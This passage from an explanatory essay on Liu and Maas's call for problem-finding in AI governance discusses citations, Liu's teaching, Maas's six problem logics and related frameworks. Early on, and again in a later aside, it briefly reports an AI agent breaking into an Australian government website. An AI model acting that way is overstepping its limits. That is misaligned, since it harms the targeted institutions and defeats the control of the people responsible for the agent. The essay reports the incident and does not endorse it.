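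Liu and Maas could reply that they mean problem-finding to complement work on known harms. A researcher who charts a long-term course can also start from present harms, which are often the best evidence of where society is heading.

Bareis and colleagues come close to this position. They want researchers to study how AI is embedded in society, since any future will develop from there, and they mention monopoly power and dependence on privately owned infrastructure among the neglected issues. Both fit Level 3 well and resemble Liu's worry about poor arrangements governments are making today. The objection is therefore stronger against stories of runaway machines than against long-term research in general.

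Speculative cases can also become real. In September 2024, when Bareis and colleagues searched for their papers, no AI agent was known to have broken into an Australian government website. One did so 21 months later. The break-in was far less serious than human extinction, but if officials had considered the possibility, OpenAI might have had a better place to report it than an inbox for public tips.

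The reply doesn't settle how to divide limited time and money. Research at different levels can be complementary and still compete for the same staff. The abstract gives no rule for allocating them, so a small ministry could accept the whole framework and still assign everyone to Level 1.

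## How the paper has been received and what its authors did next

No other researchers appear to have published a sustained critique of Liu and Maas's article or a study that applies its four levels, though a full check of the works that cite it might find one.

### Citations and uses

Schneider, Abraham and colleagues (2020) do cite the article in *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses*, which proposes a framework for companies that use AI. (They posted the paper in 2020 and revised it later, which is how it can cite an article from 2021.) They cite Liu and Maas once, in the introduction, for "some debate on the disruptiveness of AI on governance", without mentioning problem-finding. They then set that debate aside and build on existing frameworks for governing data and information technology.

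The business paper is itself a clear case of problem-solving. Schneider and colleagues define AI governance as the rules, practices and processes that keep a company's AI in line with its strategies and objectives, which takes the objectives as given. But they did look for gaps. A database search returned 1,627 hits, including many duplicates, and they kept 30 articles. These had little on some topics, such as how a company should value its data. Schneider and colleagues compared the articles with the older frameworks and searched separately for whatever was missing.

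This method works well for topics that already have a category in an older framework. Schneider and colleagues also created new categories when a work did not fit, so the method can find unexpected topics, but only if somebody has already written about them.

An undated page on the University of Copenhagen's research portal gives Liu and Maas's 2020 companion article, on how AI disrupts law, 45 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, and 459 downloads. Without a reliable count for the 2021 article, nobody can say which of the two has had more influence. Citation counts are also crude, since the single sentence in the business paper counts as much as a study that used all four levels.

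If others have rarely applied the framework, it may be because the four levels are more useful to someone who chooses a research agenda for a whole group, and such people seldom publish their reasons for choosing it. A lawyer, by contrast, can apply the 2020 model to drones in one article.

### Liu's courses

Liu has tried to teach problem-finding. His University of Copenhagen page lists three courses for PhD candidates, on how ignorance and uncertainty can drive doctoral work, ways to model legal disruption, and innovation in legal research. Their stated purpose is to engage candidates with problem-finding "as opposed to the traditional problem-solving". The page is undated, and parts of it refer to autumn 2021 as upcoming, so some of the courses may be older than the article.

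Liu also runs a master's course on AI and legal disruption, in which students discuss assigned papers instead of listening to lectures. According to the page, each seminar ends with more problems than it began with. The journal *Retskraft* published a collection of the students' final papers as a special issue. Liu wants students to learn to spot the most relevant problem, or the most relevant part of one, and to match it to their own skills and motivation. Matching problems to people makes sense for governance too, because a ministry can do little with a newly found problem if none of its staff can work on it.

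Students seem to like this approach. Liu won a university teaching prize in 2021, and students praise his passion for the subject in course evaluations. But popularity doesn't show that his students find problems other people miss. The university could test this by asking outside experts to judge the questions in thesis proposals from his courses and from ordinary ones, without telling them which were which. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi did something similar when they had critics assess the art students' drawings.

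The method could also have a drawback. Liu's PhD courses invite candidates to consider how uncertainty might change the core of their theses. This could save someone from working for three years on a badly chosen question, but a candidate who keeps reopening the question may never finish.

Liu's research has since moved towards climate geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. On his page, he predicts that people will use the overshoot of climate goals to justify geoengineering, and he calls for more attention to how to govern it. The move fits the abstract of the 2021 article, in which Liu and Maas offer their framework for policy areas beyond AI. However, his page does not connect the four levels with geoengineering, and other researchers had recognised the problem of governing it long before.

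### Maas's six problem logics

Maas developed a different tool for deciding what kind of problem a regulator faces, which sorts the challenges of AI governance into six types, each with its own "problem logic". It is part of a doctoral dissertation that Maas submitted in September 2020 and presented in April 2021, so it dates from the same period as the article and is not a sequel to it. In *‘Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change’ (PhD dissertation)*, a later online post, Maas describes the dissertation as a study of how to govern "a changing technology, in a changing world", with governance systems that may themselves change.

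The six logics appear again in Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, names them without defining each one. The explanations below are therefore interpretations of the names, and the self-driving car example was added as an illustration.

- **Ethical challenges.** A use of AI may conflict with people's rights or values. Cars that film every street record pedestrians who never agreed to it.
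- **Security threats.** People may attack an AI system or use it to attack others. A criminal could take control of a car remotely.
- **Physical safety risks.** A system may injure someone although nobody meant any harm, as when a car fails to detect a cyclist.
- **Structural changes.** AI may alter the conditions in which people and institutions make decisions. Cheap driverless taxis could draw so many passengers from the buses that a city cuts its routes, which would strand people who can't afford a taxi.
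- **Common benefits.** Some gains from AI depend on cooperation. Carmakers could prevent accidents by sharing their records of near misses, but each has commercial reasons to keep its own records private.
- **Disruption in governance.** AI may undermine or change the tools that governments use. Courts punish dangerous driving with fines and bans, which presuppose a human driver.

According to Rayón-Viña, a regulator should ask which logic dominates in each case and then choose legal or institutional tools that fit it. Officials who regard a crash as a safety failure will probably want stricter tests before cars go on sale, but if someone hacked the car, they need computer security rules and a criminal investigation.

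The six logics rest on a more general argument by Maas that regulators should concentrate on the social changes AI brings about. Maas describes AI in four layers: computing techniques, the capabilities they produce, the applications people build with them, and the resulting changes in behaviour, social relations and power. Rayón-Viña explains that people who focus on the technology itself tend to exaggerate how new it is and overlook how it continues familiar problems such as market power and inequality.

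This warning is a useful check on problem-finding, because researchers whose job is to discover new problems have an incentive to describe old ones as new. For example, if driverless taxis put bus companies out of business, the city may need a specialist in competition law or public transport more than a new theory of AI.

The six logics partly count as problem-finding, because they can help people see that they have framed a known problem too narrowly. City officials who think of driverless cars only as a safety matter might reach structural changes on the list and start to ask about buses. But the list only gives them types of problem to look for. They still have to think of the buses themselves, and they could miss a problem that fits none of the six types. They might also stop too early if they ask only which logic prevails, since one technology can raise all six kinds of problem at once.

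### Who would do the work

Rayón-Viña thinks the most interesting part of this framework is the question of what kind of problem a regulator faces, but doubts that many public administrations could use the framework. They would need analytical skills and coordination across sectors, and many have neither, especially if they are short of specialists and under strong political pressure.

In the book, Maas proposes relying on "epistemic communities", networks of people with recognised expertise in a policy area, who could explain the research to officials. Rayón-Viña replies that Maas does not explore in detail how to build this capacity, or who would fund and oversee the work of turning theory into regulatory decisions.

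Rayón-Viña's review criticizes the book and does not discuss the 2021 article, so its criticisms may not all apply to problem-finding. The worry about weak administrations is less serious for the article, because Liu and Maas call for research, which universities and independent institutes can do. A small ministry could read the findings without employing its own team to search for problems.

The question about money is harder to answer for problem-finding than for the six logics. An official can sort a known case into six categories in an afternoon, but a search for unrecognised problems has no natural end. A funder who sees no results after two years can't tell whether the researchers searched badly or there was nothing to find. Governments pay for open-ended research in other fields, so this is no reason to reject the idea. But its supporters would need to explain how a funder should judge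 progress.

AI companies could afford to pay, and they know their systems best, but they may prefer researchers to find problems that don't threaten their business. Rayón-Viña makes a related criticism, that in the book Maas says too little about why those who profit from secrecy would accept limits on themselves, and little about who gains and who loses from each reform. The same difficulty would affect people looking for new problems, because much of the evidence they need is privately held. In the Medicare case, for example, OpenAI found the record of the breach in its own files, which no outside researcher could have searched.

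### Clarifying the problem

Maas later surveyed the governance of advanced AI, a more specialised field that deals mainly with powerful future systems and their possible extreme risks. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) sorts the field's literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies what various actors could do about it, and work that recommends policies.

Researchers who clarify the problem try to estimate what Maas calls strategic parameters, the features of the world that largely determine what sort of challenge advanced AI will pose, and so which responses make sense. Some are technical, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard it will be to align with human intentions. Others concern who is likely to build and use it, or when governments will be able to influence its development.

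Researchers have estimated when advanced AI will arrive, for instance, by extrapolating from the history of economic growth, surveying experts, and collecting forecasts from prediction platforms. Some have also looked at real interest rates, which they took as a sign that financial markets did not expect it soon. The timing matters a great deal for policy, since a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late if the technology arrived in three.

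Most of this work maps questions that researchers already recognise. Everyone in the field knows that timing matters, but they disagree about the date. Under the definition of problem-finding used here, better estimates of a known uncertainty count only if they lead someone to ask a new question or restate an old one.

Two features of *Advanced AI Governance* come closer. Maas sometimes lists a topic without sources to show that little or no literature on it turned up, as with building advanced AI by merging human and digital cognition. These empty entries can direct researchers to neglected subjects, but only to ones Maas had already recognised. Maas also estimates that the review covers at most about 70% of the relevant work, partly because so much of it is unpublished. Some apparent gaps may therefore already have been filled in private.

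The review also lists wargames and historical case studies as ways to understand the problem. In a wargame, participants act out a crisis and respond to each other's moves. A player may do something the organisers had not foreseen, so a wargame is more likely to expose an unrecognised problem than another survey about dates.

Maas's survey also complicates the 2021 paper's argument. Liu and Maas had written that AI governance strategies were mostly aimed at pre-defined problems. Two years later, Maas reported that most substantive work on advanced AI governance sought to reduce uncertainty about the challenge itself, and that there was more organised literature describing the problem than making concrete proposals. Both statements can be true, because the 2021 claim covers AI governance as a whole and the later one covers a smaller community. But that community may need people who can draft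 a workable law more than it needs additional people to study the problem.

### Lists, warning signs and easier problems

Some researchers have taken a more practical approach and published lists of open problems. Reuel and colleagues' *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) is a catalogue for technical researchers and their funders. It covers technical work that can help identify where governments need to intervene, assess whether a measure would succeed, or enforce it. According to interface's web page of the same name, the problems fall under six capacities: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation (turning aims into practical standards) and monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem.

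A catalogue like this is easier to act on than an open-ended search, because a funder can choose an item, hire someone with the right skills, and check later whether they have solved it. A computer scientist who has never thought about policy can also see where to start. However, the catalogue can list only problems that somebody has already stated. Reuel and colleagues call it incomplete, which invites others to add to it, but monitoring the ecosystem seems the most likely way to find entries that nobody has thought of yet.

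In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose using early warning signs to prepare for change, in support of what their subtitle calls "anticipatory and democratic governance". The title refers to the canaries that coal miners took underground because gas would affect the birds before it affected people.

The comparison also shows why warning signs can't replace problem-finding. Miners took canaries because they already knew about the gas, and a canary wouldn't have helped them detect a weak roof. A government likewise has to suspect a danger before it can choose a sign to watch for. Once it does, a warning sign is probably more useful than a general instruction to be vigilant, because officials can agree in advance how to respond when the sign appears.

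*Discerning Between the "easy" and "Hard" Problems of AI Governance* (Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2023) challenges Liu and Maas's priorities most directly, by defending ordinary problem-solving. Minkkinen and Mäntymäki define the "easy" problem as keeping an organisation's AI in line with laws, values and norms. Organisations can solve this provisionally by dealing with bias, harm and lack of transparency. The "hard" problem is that AI is transforming organisations and whole societies, which they think people must keep trying to make sense of. They also warn that partial solutions may create unforeseen issues.

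The division between the easy and hard problems resembles Liu and Maas's division between problem-solving and problem-finding, though this is not evidence that either pair influenced the other. Minkkinen and Mäntymäki agree that societies should keep paying attention to the hard problem, but they claim that work on the easy problem helps with it, because responsible practices in organisations reinforce each other. If they are right, a small ministry that assigns all its staff to known problems is making a reasonable choice.

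That depends on whether anyone combines the results. Suppose a bank checks its lending software for bias and keeps good records. Those records could help show that several banks now use similar software and reject the same people, who can no longer get a loan anywhere. Each bank might pass its own audit, and none would have much reason to compare its rejections with its competitors'.
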